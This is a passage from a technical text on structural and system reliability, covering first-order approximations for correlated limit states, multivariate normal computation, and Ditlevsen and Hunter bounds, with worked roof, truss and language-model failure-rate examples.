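The output rises over the four steps and is closest to the limit at the end. Larger budgets for the late steps therefore allow a larger input, but violations become more frequent.

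In all three cases, the prediction errors exceeded the margins on about 6% of runs, far below the certified 22%. The union bound explains little of this gap. Calafiore's formula for the expected error rate at each step gives a total of 10/121, or 8.3%, so overlap between the steps accounts only for the drop from 8.3% to 6%. The difference between 8.3% and 22% is an allowance for having only 120 calibration runs.

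An engineer can avoid the split by calibrating on the largest error in each run, which counts a run with several violations only once. In Calafiore's simulations this gave slightly tighter margins, but they were the same at every step. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) criticises separate budgets because they set each margin in isolation. It assigns the probability to the single event that the whole sequence of errors stays inside a tube, and takes each step's margin from the tube's cross-section.

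Separate budgets are least suitable for a controller that must run indefinitely. Their sum is finite only if they shrink towards zero, so the margins grow without limit when errors are normally distributed. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) proposes a method for this case that does not use Boole's inequality.

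## First-order approximation for several limit states

The simple bounds ignore how the failures overlap. When the limit-state functions are smooth, the first-order approximation can estimate the overlap from the angles between the direction vectors α_i, with little extra computation. Meinen and Steenbergen (2025) report in *Application of the Rosenblatt transformation in First-Order System Reliability approximations* that M. Hohenbichler and R. Rackwitz introduced this method for systems in 1982 and that engineers still use it widely.

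### From tangent planes to correlated variables

Let U be the vector of uncertain inputs in standard normal space. The method then runs as follows:

1. Find the design point β_iα_i of each limit state.
2. Replace each limit-state surface with its tangent plane at that point, so that F_i becomes the event α_i·U ≥ β_i.
3. Define Z_i = α_i·U, so that criterion i fails when Z_i reaches β_i.
4. Compute the correlation ρ_ij between every pair Z_i and Z_j, and collect the results in a matrix R.
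5. Compute the probability that at least one Z_i reaches its β_i (for a series system) or that all of them do (for a parallel system).

Each Z_i is a standard normal variable, as in the case of a single limit state. For the correlation, multiply out Z_iZ_j. This gives a sum of terms α_ikα_jlU_kU_l, where α_ik is the k-th component of α_i. The inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of U_kU_l is 1 when k = l and 0 otherwise. Only the matching terms remain:

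ρ_ij = α_i1α_j1 + α_i2α_j2 + … + α_inα_jn = α_i·α_j.

Both vectors have unit length, so this is the cosine of the angle between them. The correlation between two failures is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction and 0 when the vectors are at right angles.

Suppose two roofs like the one in the earlier example, each with mean strength 3.5 and mean load 2, stand side by side under the same snow. Their strengths are independent, but the load S is the same for both. In the coordinates (u_R1, u_R2, u_S), the direction vectors are α_1 = (−0.64, 0, 0.77) and α_2 = (0, −0.64, 0.77). Only the load components contribute to their dot product, so the correlation is 0.77² = 0.59, which is the load's share of the uncertainty in each roof.

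Let Φ_m(b; R) be the probability that m jointly normal variables, with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation matrix R, all lie below the corresponding thresholds b_i. A series system survives if every Z_i stays below β_i, so

P_F ≈ 1 − Φ_m(β; R).

A parallel system fails if every Z_i is at least β_i, which is the same as every −Z_i being at most −β_i. The variables −Z_i have the same joint distribution as the Z_i, so

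P_F ≈ Φ_m(−β; R).

Both formulas are exact when the limit-state surfaces are planes, as they are for the roofs. Each roof has β = 3.84 and collapses with probability 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. With a correlation of 0.59, the probability that both collapse is 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, and the probability that at least one does is 1.20 × 10⁻⁴. Treating the collapses as independent would hardly change the probability of at least one collapse, but it would underestimate the probability of both by a factor of about 650.

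### Two limit states with β = 3

Sørensen (1998), in *Last og Sikkerhed*, compares systems of two limit states, each with β = 3, that differ only in the angle between the direction vectors. The table adds the underlying probabilities and one more angle.

| Correlation | Angle | Joint probability p_12 | Series P_F | Series index | Parallel index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 180° | 0 | 2.70 × 10⁻³ | 2.78 | infinite |
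| 0 | 90° | 1.82 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.70 × 10⁻³ | 2.78 | 4.63 |
| 0.71 | 45° | 2.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.46 × 10⁻³ | 2.81 | 3.49 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 6.10 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.09 × 10⁻³ | 2.86 | 3.23 |
| 1 | 0° | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Sørensen gives 4.48 for the parallel index at 45°, which is inconsistent with the series index of 2.81 for the same pair. The series index corresponds to P_F = 0.00246. Since P_F = p_1 + p_2 − p_12 and p_1 = p_2 = 0.00135, the joint probability p_12 must be 2 × 0.00135 − 0.00246 = 0.00024, which corresponds to a parallel index of 3.49.

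Correlation between limit states affects the failure probability of a parallel system much more than that of a series system. Going from independence to full correlation halves the series failure probability but raises the parallel one by a factor of 741. This is because the joint failure probability p_12 is the parallel system's failure probability, while in a series system it is only a small correction to the sum of the individual probabilities. If an engineer estimates the correlation at 0.9 when it is really 0.71, the series failure probability comes out 15% too low, which rarely matters, but the parallel one comes out 2.6 times too high.

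### The joint design point of a parallel system

In a series system, each limit state is naturally replaced by its tangent plane at its own design point, because that is the most likely point at which it causes the system to fail. A parallel system may not fail at that point, because the other limit states may not be violated there. Most of its failure probability lies near the *joint design point*, the point nearest the origin at which every failure event occurs.

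For example, suppose F_1 happens when U_1 ≥ 2 + U_2²/4, and F_2 happens when U_2 ≥ 2. The separate design points are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both have β = 2 and their directions are at right angles, so the separate tangent planes give P_F = Φ(−2)² = 5.2 × 10⁻⁴. But the boundary of F_1 is curved and reaches U_1 = 3 at U_2 = 2, so the joint design point is (3, 2).

At that point the tangent to the boundary of F_1 is the line U_1 = 1 + U_2, which is 0.71 from the origin. The boundary of F_2 is still at distance 2, and the correlation is now −0.71. These values give P_F = 1.30 × 10⁻⁵. Numerical integration over the true region gives 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, so the joint design point gives an error of 5%, while the separate points overestimate the probability by a factor of about 42. If the boundary curved the other way, the separate points could underestimate it.

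The reliability index of F_1 is still 2, not the distance 0.71. In the formula Φ_m(−β; R) for a parallel system, each β_i is the distance from the origin to the plane tangent to the i-th limit-state surface at the joint design point, and R is computed from the directions of the planes' normals.

The joint design point is the point that minimises |u| subject to g_i ≤ 0 for every i. Sørensen linearises only the limit states whose surfaces pass through this point and drops those that are already well past failure there. In an example with four limit states and two inputs, the joint design point is (−1.23, 2.16), where only two of the surfaces meet. The two tangent planes lie 2.02 and 1.81 from the origin and have a correlation of about 0.2, which gives the system a reliability index of about 2.9.

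Song warns that using separate design points for a parallel system can cause huge errors when the surfaces are curved, but adds that the joint point may be hard to find or may not exist. It does not exist, for instance, if the failures cannot happen together. Song suggests adaptive sampling as another way to locate the important region. Even an approximation at the correct joint point can leave out part of the probability if a second such point is almost as close.

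### Computing the probability of a pair

For two limit states, the joint failure probability needs only a single integral:

p_ij = Φ(−β_i)Φ(−β_j) + ∫ from 0 to ρ_ij of f(t) dt,

f(t) = exp(−(β_i² + β_j² − 2tβ_iβ_j) / (2(1 − t²))) / (2π√(1 − t²)).

The first term is the joint probability if the events were independent. f(t) is the joint density of two standard normal variables with correlation t, evaluated at (β_i, β_j). It is also the rate at which the joint probability grows with the correlation, so integrating it from 0 to ρ_ij adds the effect of dependence. An ordinary numerical routine can evaluate the integral almost instantly.

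As a rule of thumb, Haukaas suggests that the correlation must exceed about 0.5 before the joint probability becomes significant. With β = 3 for both limit states and a correlation of 0.5, p_12 is 8.2 × 10⁻⁵. That is only 6% of each limit state's failure probability, so the rule is reasonable for series systems. It would be misleading for a parallel system, because 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ is 45 times the joint probability for independent events.

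*Wedge bounds* avoid the integral altogether. In the plane that contains α_i and α_j, the boundaries of the two failure events are straight lines that cross at a corner, and both events happen in the wedge beyond that corner. Measured along α_i, the corner lies at distance β_i from the origin. Measured at right angles to α_i, on the side towards α_j, it lies at distance

γ_j = (β_j − ρ_ijβ_i) / √(1 − ρ_ij²).

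The quarter-plane beyond the corner in both of these directions has probability q_i = Φ(−β_i)Φ(−γ_j), because the coordinates along the two directions are independent. Exchanging i and j gives a second quarter-plane with the same corner, and its probability is q_j.

If the correlation is positive, the wedge is wider than a right angle. Each quarter-plane then fits inside it, and together they cover it, so

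max(q_i, q_j) ≤ p_ij ≤ q_i + q_j.

If the correlation is negative, the wedge is narrower than a right angle and lies inside both quarter-planes, so p_ij is between 0 and the smaller of q_i and q_j.

For the pair with β = 3 and correlation 0.71, γ is 1.24 and each quarter-plane has probability 0.00135 × 0.107 = 1.44 × 10⁻⁴. The bounds are therefore 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.89 × 10⁻⁴, and the exact value, 2.38 × 10⁻⁴, lies between them. For positive correlations, the upper bound is at most twice the lower one. Sørensen suggests using their average as an estimate and evaluating the integral when the bounds are too far apart. Pair probabilities are also the main input to the Ditlevsen bounds on a union.

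### More than two limit states

Φ_m has no closed formula in general, and Sørensen considers direct numerical integration too expensive from about five dimensions. An important exception is the case where every pair has the same correlation ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. One can then write

Z_i = √ρ T + √(1 − ρ) V_i,

where T and V_1, …, V_m are independent standard normal variables. T represents a cause that all the limit states have in common, such as the snow on the roofs. Once T has a known value t, the Z_i are independent and their probabilities multiply. Averaging over T leaves a single integral, which C. W. Dunnett and M. Sobel published in 1955:

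Φ_m(β; R) = ∫ φ(t) Π Φ((β_i − √ρ t)/√(1 − ρ)) dt.

Here φ is the standard normal density, the product Π runs over all m limit states, and t runs from minus to plus infinity. Replacing each β_i with −β_i gives the integral for a parallel system.

With ten limit states, β = 3 for each and ρ = 0.5, the series system fails with probability 0.0110, compared with 0.0134 if the limit states were independent. The parallel system fails with probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.0 × 10⁻²⁹ under independence. If half of the variance in each margin comes from a common cause, assuming independence therefore greatly understates the probability that all ten safeguards fail.

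When the correlations are unequal, an engineer can replace them all with their average. Sørensen tries this on a series system of four limit states, with reliability indices from 3.51 to 4.00 and correlations from 0.49 to 0.96. Using the average of 0.786 gives P_F = 4.28 × 10⁻⁴, whereas the four planes with their actual correlations give about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. The error is on the safe side here, and Sørensen expects the same in many cases.

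Song instead gives each limit state its own dependence r_i on the common cause, so that ρ_ij = r_i r_j, and chooses the r_i that best fit the true correlations. The probability is still a single integral. For the components of a bridge in an earthquake, the fitted correlations differed from the true ones by about 3% on average. If one common cause isn't enough, Song adds more, and each adds a dimension to the integral.

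#### Genz's sampling method

For an arbitrary correlation matrix, most software uses a method that A. Genz published in 1992. It handles the thresholds one at a time. As *Parallel Approximations for High-Dimensional Multivariate Normal Probability Computation in Confidence Region Detection* (2024) sets out, it begins by writing R as LLᵀ, where L is a matrix with zeros above its diagonal. Then Z = LY, where the Y_i are independent standard normal variables, and Z_i depends only on Y_1 to Y_i. To estimate the probability that every Z_i is below b_i:

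1. Compute e_1, the probability that Y_1 is low enough for Z_1 to be below b_1.
2. Draw a value of Y_1 at random from those that satisfy this condition.
3. Given that value, compute e_2, the probability that Y_2 is low enough for Z_2 to be below b_2, and draw Y_2 in the same way.
4. Continue to the last variable and multiply e_1e_2…e_m.
5. Repeat many times and average the products.

In the earlier parallel system with β = 3 and correlation 0.71, both thresholds are −3, so the first factor is e_1 = Φ(−3) = 0.00135. If the random draw gives the median of the permitted values, Y_1 = −3.205, then Z_2 is below −3 when Y_2 is below −1.04. This gives e_2 = 0.150 and a product of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is close to the exact answer of 2.38 × 10⁻⁴ after a single draw. Drawing pairs and counting joint failures would take about 4,200 draws on average to find one joint failure.

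The order of the variables affects the accuracy, so programs usually rearrange them first. *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (2011) quotes Genz's original assessment that the method gave reliable and moderately accurate results for up to ten variables. Later versions improved the method considerably. The R package *mnorm* (2026) uses numerical integration for two or three variables. For more, it uses sequential sampling with reordered variables and an evenly spread sequence of points instead of random ones. *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* (2016), by Z. I. Botev, develops a successor that changes the distribution from which the method draws each variable.

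#### Equivalent components

The *equivalent-component method*, which goes back to *Equivalent Components in First-Order System Reliability* (Gollwitzer and Rackwitz, 1983), reduces a system in stages by replacing a group of limit states with a single plane and then treating that plane like any other limit state. The plane has the same failure probability P as the group, so its reliability index is −Φ⁻¹(P). Its direction is chosen so that a small shift in the inputs changes the plane's index in the same way as the group's.

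To make mixed systems manageable, Sørensen computes the probability of each cut set as a parallel system and replaces the cut set with an equivalent plane. The correlations between these planes are again products of their direction vectors, and the ten-bar truss with its nineteen cut sets becomes a series system of nineteen planes. The union of cut sets can also be expanded by inclusion and exclusion, which adds the probabilities of single cut sets, subtracts those of pairs, adds those of triples and so on. For the truss, this expansion would need 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 terms.

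Replacing two limit states with one equivalent plane loses information about the shape of the failure region. Suppose a series system has two limit states with β = 3 and directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their equivalent plane has index 2.78 and direction (0.71, 0.71). Adding a third limit state identical to the first leaves the true failure probability at 0.0027. But the third limit state has a correlation of only 0.71 with the equivalent plane, so combining the two gives about 0.0037. Merging the two identical limit states first gives the right answer, so the result depends on the order of merging.

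Sørensen also cautions that engineers often can't realistically model how loads shift after several major elements have failed, and that the reliability model should be no more refined than the structural model justifies.

### Dependent inputs in large systems

The formula α_i·α_j assumes that all the direction vectors are in the same coordinates. This is a burden in large systems, such as the flood defences Meinen and Steenbergen mention, which have 1,000 random variables and 500 components. Every design-point search would have to include all 1,000 variables. The 2017 paper *New Perspective on Application of First-Order Reliability Method for Estimating System Reliability* shows that each search needs only the variables in its own limit state, and then maps the resulting design points into the full space to obtain the correlations.

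Meinen and Steenbergen use a shortcut by Roscoe and colleagues for components that have the same kinds of variables, such as sections of a dike:

ρ_ij = Σ α_ikα_jkρ_k,

where ρ_k is the correlation between variable k in one component and the same variable in the other. For the two roofs, the strengths have correlation 0 and the loads have correlation 1, which gives 0.59 as before. If the timber came from the same supplier and the strengths had a correlation of 0.5, the result would be 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.59 = 0.80. The formula is exact only if different variables in different components, such as the strength of one roof and the load on another, are independent.

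Meinen and Steenbergen mainly study how to convert dependent inputs into independent ones. The *Rosenblatt transformation* converts the first variable using its own distribution, the second using its distribution given the first, and so on. Genz's method works through its variables in essentially the same way, as *Normal variance mixtures* (2019) points out. All n! possible orders of n variables are mathematically valid, but they can bend the limit-state surfaces differently, and then the tangent planes give different results.

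Meinen and Steenbergen's first example has two components, each of which fails when 8X_1 + 2X_2 falls below 1. X_1 and X_2 are dependent and exponentially distributed. They first suppose the two components have the same inputs, so they always fail together and the system fails as often as either component. With a *Gaussian* dependence, meaning that X_1 and X_2 are related in the same way as two correlated normal variables, either order of the variables gives a component failure probability of 0.098. But the direction vector is (0.992, 0.128) for one order and (0.795, 0.606) for the other.

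If the engineer uses the same order for both components, the components' correlation is 1 and P_F is 0.098, close to the 0.093 from simulation. If two engineers each analyse one component and choose different orders, the product of the direction vectors is 0.87 and P_F rises to 0.133. This product has no meaning because the vectors belong to different coordinates, even though neither engineer has made a mistake. With the *Frank copula*, another common form of dependence, even the component probabilities differ, at 0.102 and 0.114.

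Meinen and Steenbergen then examined series systems of up to ten components with curved limit states, Frank dependence and component failure probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². In most cases, changing the order for all components altered the system failure probability by 10% to 30%. They left out some results at 10⁻⁵ because the routine for Φ_m was not accurate enough. This risk is greater for series systems because 1 − Φ_m is then the tiny difference between 1 and a number very close to it. Meinen and Steenbergen recommend that everyone who works on a system agree on the order in advance and record it.

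The study covers only series systems, where these differences are modest. An error that turns a correlation of 1 into 0.87 would matter far more in a parallel system, which fails only if all its safeguards fail.

### Finding the inputs that matter

Papaioannou and Straub use the tangent planes to find which uncertain inputs contribute most to system failure. The variable I equals 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. The *first-order index* of an input is the share of the variance of I that comes from that input alone. Its *total-effect index* also includes the share from its interactions with other inputs. An engineer can use the first-order index to decide what to measure more precisely, and the total-effect index to identify inputs that can safely be treated as constants.

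The first-order index of input k can be calculated by imagining a second copy of the system that has the same value of input k but independent values of all other inputs. The more input k determines whether the system fails, the more often the two copies have the same outcome. Each copy has m planes, so the probability that both survive is a normal probability with 2m variables. The correlation between planes i and j is α_i·α_j if they are in the same copy and α_ikα_jk if they are in different copies, because the copies share only input k. Subtracting the square of one copy's survival probability from this probability gives the variance due to input k, and dividing that variance by P_F(1 − P_F) gives the first-order index.

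For two planes with indices of 2 and 3, the first-order indices of the series system closely follow those of the more likely failure. In the parallel system, they follow those of the less likely failure, because that condition is harder to meet. Better measurements of the inputs behind the most frequent failure may therefore reveal little about when a set of safeguards will fail together.

Papaioannou and Straub also test the method on a steel frame with four collapse modes, three uncertain bending strengths and one uncertain load. The tangent planes give P_F = 5.57 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 5.32 × 10⁻⁴ from 100 million simulated cases. The first-order index of the load is 0.557 from the tangent planes and 0.558 from simulation, and its total-effect index is 1.00 from both. Estimating all the indices by simulation took 600 million evaluations of the limit-state functions, while the tangent planes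 required none beyond those used to find the design points.

The normal probabilities were harder to compute because the correlations between the four modes lay between 0.975 and 0.992, which made the matrices nearly singular. The sampling method needed 100 million draws to converge. Each draw takes little computation because it doesn't involve the structural model, but the number needed grows when many limit states are strongly correlated. Papaioannou and Straub suggest that reliability bounds could replace the full calculation in such cases.

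The method is less accurate for a mixed system in which a bar supports a beam, with three cut sets of two failure events each. With normal inputs, all the limit-state surfaces are planes and the results are exact. With lognormal strengths, the linear approximation gives P_F = 2.61 × 10⁻⁴, while simulation gives 2.22 × 10⁻⁴. Papaioannou and Straub linearised each limit state at its own design point, and they note that using the joint design point of each cut set would have been better.

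## Ditlevsen bounds from the joint probabilities of pairs

The simple bounds need only the separate probabilities p_i but are often too wide. The full first-order calculation gives a single value, but it needs smooth limit states and the m-dimensional normal function Φ_m. The *Ditlevsen bounds* are a compromise that uses the p_i and the joint probability p_ij of each pair. Computing p_ij takes at most one integral for two tangent planes, or a count of joint failures for two pass/fail verdicts.

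Number the failure events of a series system from 1 to m, in any order. Then

p_1 + Σ max(0, p_i − Σ_{j<i} p_ij) ≤ P_F ≤ Σ p_i − Σ max_{j<i} p_ij.

The first sum on the right runs over all the events, and the two sums that contain a maximum run from i = 2 to m. Both bounds are sums of estimates of how much probability each event adds to the ones before it. For each event, the lower bound subtracts the overlap with every earlier event, and the upper bound subtracts only the largest single overlap.

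The language model in the earlier example invents a medical dose on 0.5% of prompts, reveals private data on 0.2% and gives dangerous instructions on 0.1%. Suppose a developer runs all three checks on the same prompts and finds that the first and second failures occur together on 0.04% of them, the first and third on 0.05%, and the second and third on 0.03%. The lower bound is 0.5 + (0.2 − 0.04) + (0.1 − 0.05 − 0.03) = 0.68%, and the upper bound is 0.8 − 0.04 − 0.05 = 0.71%. The simple bounds were 0.5% and 0.8%.

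### Derivation with indicator functions

Ditlevsen and Madsen derive both bounds from variables that are either 0 or 1. Let I_i equal 1 on inputs where F_i happens and 0 on all others. The average of I_i is p_i, and the average of the product I_iI_j is p_ij. Let I_F do the same for system failure. Each failing input belongs to exactly one event that comes first in the order, so

I_F = I_1 + I_2(1 − I_1) + I_3(1 − I_1)(1 − I_2) + … + I_m(1 − I_1)…(1 − I_{m−1}).

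For the upper bound, note that a product of zeros and ones is never larger than any of its factors. In the i-th term, one can therefore keep the factor 1 − I_j for a single earlier event j and drop the rest:

I_i(1 − I_1)…(1 − I_{i−1}) ≤ I_i(1 − I_j) = I_i − I_iI_j.

The expected value of the right-hand side is p_i − p_ij. This holds for every earlier j, so the j with the largest p_ij gives the tightest bound. Summing these terms over i gives the upper bound.

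For the lower bound, the product can be written as a maximum:

(1 − I_1)…(1 − I_{i−1}) = max(0, 1 − I_1 − … − I_{i−1}).

If no earlier event happens, both sides are 1, and otherwise both are 0. Multiplying by I_i turns the i-th term into max(0, I_i − Σ_{j<i} I_iI_j), which is still exact. Averaging then gives an inequality. The average of max(0, X) is at least 0 and at least the average of X, so the i-th term contributes at least max(0, p_i − Σ_{j<i} p_ij).

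The argument doesn't assume normal variables, planes or smooth functions, so the bounds hold for any distribution of the inputs and any dependence between the failures, provided that the p_i and p_ij are correct. But errors in these probabilities can make the bounds wrong, and for the frame with six collapse modes, errors from the first-order approximation put the simulated value outside them.

For two events, both bounds equal p_1 + p_2 − p_12, which is exact. For three or more, the lower bound is exact if no input causes more than two failures. An input that causes three failures is subtracted too often because its last failure overlaps with two earlier ones. In the language-model example, the true failure probability is 0.68% plus the probability that all three criteria fail together. This joint probability lies between 0 and 0.03%, so the pair probabilities alone can't narrow the interval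 further.

The events can also be the cut sets of a mixed system, in which case p_ij is the probability that two cut sets occur together. Haukaas cautions that these joint probabilities can be hard to calculate. For a parallel system, the joint probabilities of pairs usually add only an upper bound on P_F, equal to the smallest p_ij.

### From Kounias to Hunter

According to Ditlevsen and Madsen, the statistician E. G. Kounias published the inequalities in 1968, but specialists in structural safety did not know of this work until the early 1980s. They reached the same results independently. E. H. Vanmarcke published the upper bound in 1973, and Ove Ditlevsen formulated the lower bound in 1979 because Cornell's simple bounds were too wide in some relevant cases.

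Meanwhile, Hunter (1976), in *An upper bound for the probability of a union*, had used graph theory to find an upper bound that does not depend on the order of the events. Draw a dot for each failure event and join the dots with m − 1 lines, so that every dot is connected to the others and the lines form no loop. This is a *spanning tree*. For any such tree,

P_F ≤ Σ p_i − (the sum of p_ij over the lines of the tree).

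If an input causes N ≥ 1 failures, the lines that join two of the N corresponding dots form no loop, so there are at most N − 1 of them. The number of failures minus the number of these lines is therefore at least 1 on every failing input. Averaging over all inputs gives the inequality.

The lowest bound of this kind comes from the tree with the largest total. J. B. Kruskal's algorithm of 1956 finds it quickly:

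1. List the pairs in decreasing order of p_ij.
2. Take the next pair on the list and draw its line, unless the line would close a loop.
3. Stop after m − 1 lines.

Vanmarcke's upper bound also uses a tree, because it links each new event to one earlier event. Hunter's bound is therefore the lowest value that Vanmarcke's formula can give over all orderings of the events. Statisticians usually attach Kounias's name to the special case of Hunter's bounds in which every other event is linked to the same central event. Structural engineers were using both Hunter's and Kounias's names by 1984, when *Discussion of “System Reliability Bounding by Conditioning”* (Ramachandran and Baker, 1984) cited them together with Vanmarcke.

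*Optimality conditions for Hunter's bound* proves that the bound is the best possible exactly when the known pair probabilities are those of a tree. An engineer who knows all the pair probabilities may therefore be able to find a tighter bound, for instance with linear programming. *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability Using Partial Information* (Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, 2017) covers formulas that require only sums of the separate and pair probabilities. For example, Σ p_i minus 2/m times the sum of all the p_ij is an upper bound, because it is the average of the bounds from all possible trees.

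### Choosing the order

Both Ditlevsen bounds depend on the order of the events. If the pair probabilities are exact, every order gives valid bounds on P_F, so one may keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, even if they come from different orders. Haukaas advises checking every order so that the bounds are not "falsely narrow", but bounds can be falsely narrow only when the pair probabilities are estimates. A search for the narrowest interval then favours the orders in which the errors happen to narrow it.

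The events are usually ordered by decreasing p_i, which Sørensen recommends from experience. The probability of the most likely event then counts in full, and the terms that drop to zero tend to be those of the least likely events, which would have added little.

Hunter's tree settles the best upper bound, but the best lower bound takes more searching. It helps to search over groups of events instead of orders. For any group J,

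P_F ≥ (the sum of p_i over J) − (the sum of p_ij over all pairs in J).

The best group gives the same bound as the best order, which starts with the members of that group. Ten events have 1,023 possible groups but 3,628,800 orders. The number of groups still doubles with each additional event, and Kuai, Alajaji and Takahara (2000), in *Tight Error Bounds for Nonuniform Signaling over AWGN Channels*, present a practical algorithm that avoids the full search. They apply it to digital communication, where an error is also a union of events because it occurs if noise moves the signal closer to any of the wrong symbols than to the correct one.

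### Four limit states in full

Sørensen works through a series system of four limit states with two uncertain inputs, which was used earlier to test the average correlation. The reliability indices are 3.51, 3.54, 3.86 and 4.00. In units of 10⁻⁵, the corresponding failure probabilities are 22.76, 20.35, 5.74 and 3.17. The simple bounds on the system failure probability are the largest of these, 22.76, and their sum, 52.02, so the system index lies between 3.28 and 3.51.

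The next table gives the wedge bounds on each joint probability and the exact value from numerical integration, also times 10⁻⁵.

| Pair | Correlation | Lower wedge bound | Upper wedge bound | Exact p_ij |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.878 | 4.09 | 7.95 | 7.25 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.712 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.17 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.962 | 2.84 | 3.09 | 3.05 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.961 | 4.18 | 5.18 | 5.05 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.714 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
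| 3 and 4 | 0.492 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

(Sørensen prints 4.71 and 0.78 as the upper wedge bounds for pairs 2 and 3 and 2 and 4. The formula gives the larger values shown here, but the difference doesn't affect the bounds on the system.)

With wedge bounds, each side of the calculation has to use the cautious end. The lower bound on P_F subtracts joint probabilities, so it needs their upper wedge bounds:

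- Limit state 1 contributes 22.76.
- Limit state 2 contributes 20.35 − 7.95 = 12.40.
- Limit state 3 contributes nothing, because 5.74 − 1.40 − 5.18 is negative.
- Limit state 4 contributes nothing, because 3.17 − 3.09 − 0.88 − 0.09 is negative.

The lower bound is therefore 35.16 × 10⁻⁵. The upper bound on P_F subtracts the largest overlap of each limit state with an earlier one, using the lower wedge bounds for the overlaps. This gives (52.02 − 4.09 − 4.18 − 2.84) × 10⁻⁵ = 40.91 × 10⁻⁵. The system index is between 3.35 and 3.39, an interval about a sixth as wide as the one from the simple bounds.

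With the exact joint probabilities, the lower bound is 22.76 + 20.35 − 7.25 = 35.86 and the upper bound is 52.02 − 7.25 − 5.05 − 3.05 = 36.67. Sørensen reports the corresponding indices as 3.381 and 3.383. Recalculating these bounds from the indices and correlations above gives 3.377 and 3.383, so the lower index should be slightly lower than reported. Both intervals are far narrower than a practical decision requires.

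Kruskal's algorithm picks the pairs 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 4. The usual order subtracts the same three, so Hunter's bound is also 36.67. Reversing the order would give bounds of 34.69 and 39.65, or indices from 3.355 to 3.392. These bounds are just as valid but about six times as far apart as those from the usual order.

In this example, the upper bound is exact for the four tangent planes. With only two input variables, the planes are lines, and sorting their direction vectors by angle gives the sequence 3, 2, 1, 4. A point that lies beyond two of these lines also lies beyond any line between them in the sequence. The failures at any point are therefore consecutive, and N consecutive failures contain exactly N − 1 neighbouring pairs. Subtracting the probabilities of the neighbouring pairs from the sum of the individual failure probabilities therefore counts every failing point once.

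### Why averaging the wedge bounds forfeits the guarantee

For comparison, Sørensen also replaces each p_ij with the average of its wedge bounds, which gives a system index between 3.36 and 3.37. Sørensen warns that the true value may lie outside this interval, and here it does, since the exact index for the four planes is 3.377.

The error comes from the pair 1 and 2, whose average is 6.02 but whose exact joint probability is 7.25. Subtracting the average gives a supposed lower bound on P_F of 22.76 + 20.35 − 6.02 = 37.09, which is higher than the true 36.67. A lower bound on P_F is guaranteed only if it subtracts at least the true overlap, and an upper bound only if it subtracts at most the true overlap. An average can be too high or too low, so using it guarantees neither bound.

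The error here is about 1%, which would hardly matter for a beam. It matters more if someone quotes the result as a guarantee or treats the narrow interval as evidence that the calculation is accurate.

### When the bounds are narrow

Ditlevsen and Madsen use a steel truss with 13 bars to show the effect of correlation. The truss carries its own weight and a snow load, both fixed. The strengths of the bars are uncertain, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, for instance because all the steel came from one supplier. The truss fails if any bar yields. All the bars have the same reliability index β, chosen so that the system index would be 4 if the strengths were independent. This requires 13 × Φ(−β) = Φ(−4), which gives β = 4.57 and a failure probability p = 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ for each bar.

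The table shows the bounds on P_F as multiples of p, calculated from the exact joint probabilities of the pairs. The exact P_F comes from the single integral for equally correlated limit states.

| Correlation | Lower bound | Exact P_F | Upper bound | System index from the bounds | Exact index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 4.00 to 4.01 | 4.01 |
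| 0.8 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 11.7 | 4.03 to 4.22 | 4.09 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 4.07 to 4.39 | 4.18 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.57 | 4.57 |

The bounds nearly coincide up to a correlation of about 0.5 or 0.6, and the system index hardly changes over that range. Ditlevsen and Madsen add that the range widens as β increases.

The two bounds differ because they subtract different numbers of joint probabilities. Thirteen bars form 78 pairs. The lower bound subtracts the joint probabilities of all 78 unless some terms drop to zero, while the upper bound subtracts only 12. At a correlation of 0.5, each joint probability is 0.6% of p, so the other 66 pairs separate the bounds by only 0.4p. At 0.8, each is 11% of p. Subtracting all 78 would then remove most of the total, and the lower bound is higher if it leaves out four of the bars. At a correlation of 1, all the bars fail together and both bounds equal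 p.

High correlation does less harm when there are few events. Zhao and colleagues consider four failure modes with indices 2.5, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5, where every pair has a correlation of 0.86. Numerical integration gives P_F = 9.89 × 10⁻³. The bounds, also times 10⁻³, depend on how one obtains the joint probabilities:

| Information used | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Separate probabilities only | 6.21 | 14.00 |
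| Wedge bounds for the pairs | 9.36 | 11.52 |
| Exact joint probabilities | 9.69 | 10.09 |

Most of the remaining width in the second row comes from the wedge bounds, not from missing information about triples. The exact integrals reduce the width by a factor of five.

Zhao and colleagues also propose a geometrical approximation to p_ij, which gives bounds of 9.82 and 10.24. Its lower bound is higher than the one from exact joint probabilities because it underestimates p_12 by 5%. Feng's 1989 approximation underestimates p_12 by 7% and raises the lower bound to 9.88, 0.1% below the true P_F. Both results happen to be correct, but a slightly larger error would have pushed the lower bound above P_F.

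The bounds can also be narrow despite high correlations if a few events dominate. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, a beam held up by cables has four failure modes with correlations of up to 0.86. The bounds are 5.779 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.790 × 10⁻⁴, and the exact value is 5.780 × 10⁻⁴. Two of the modes account for 99% of the summed probability, and their correlation is only 0.41.

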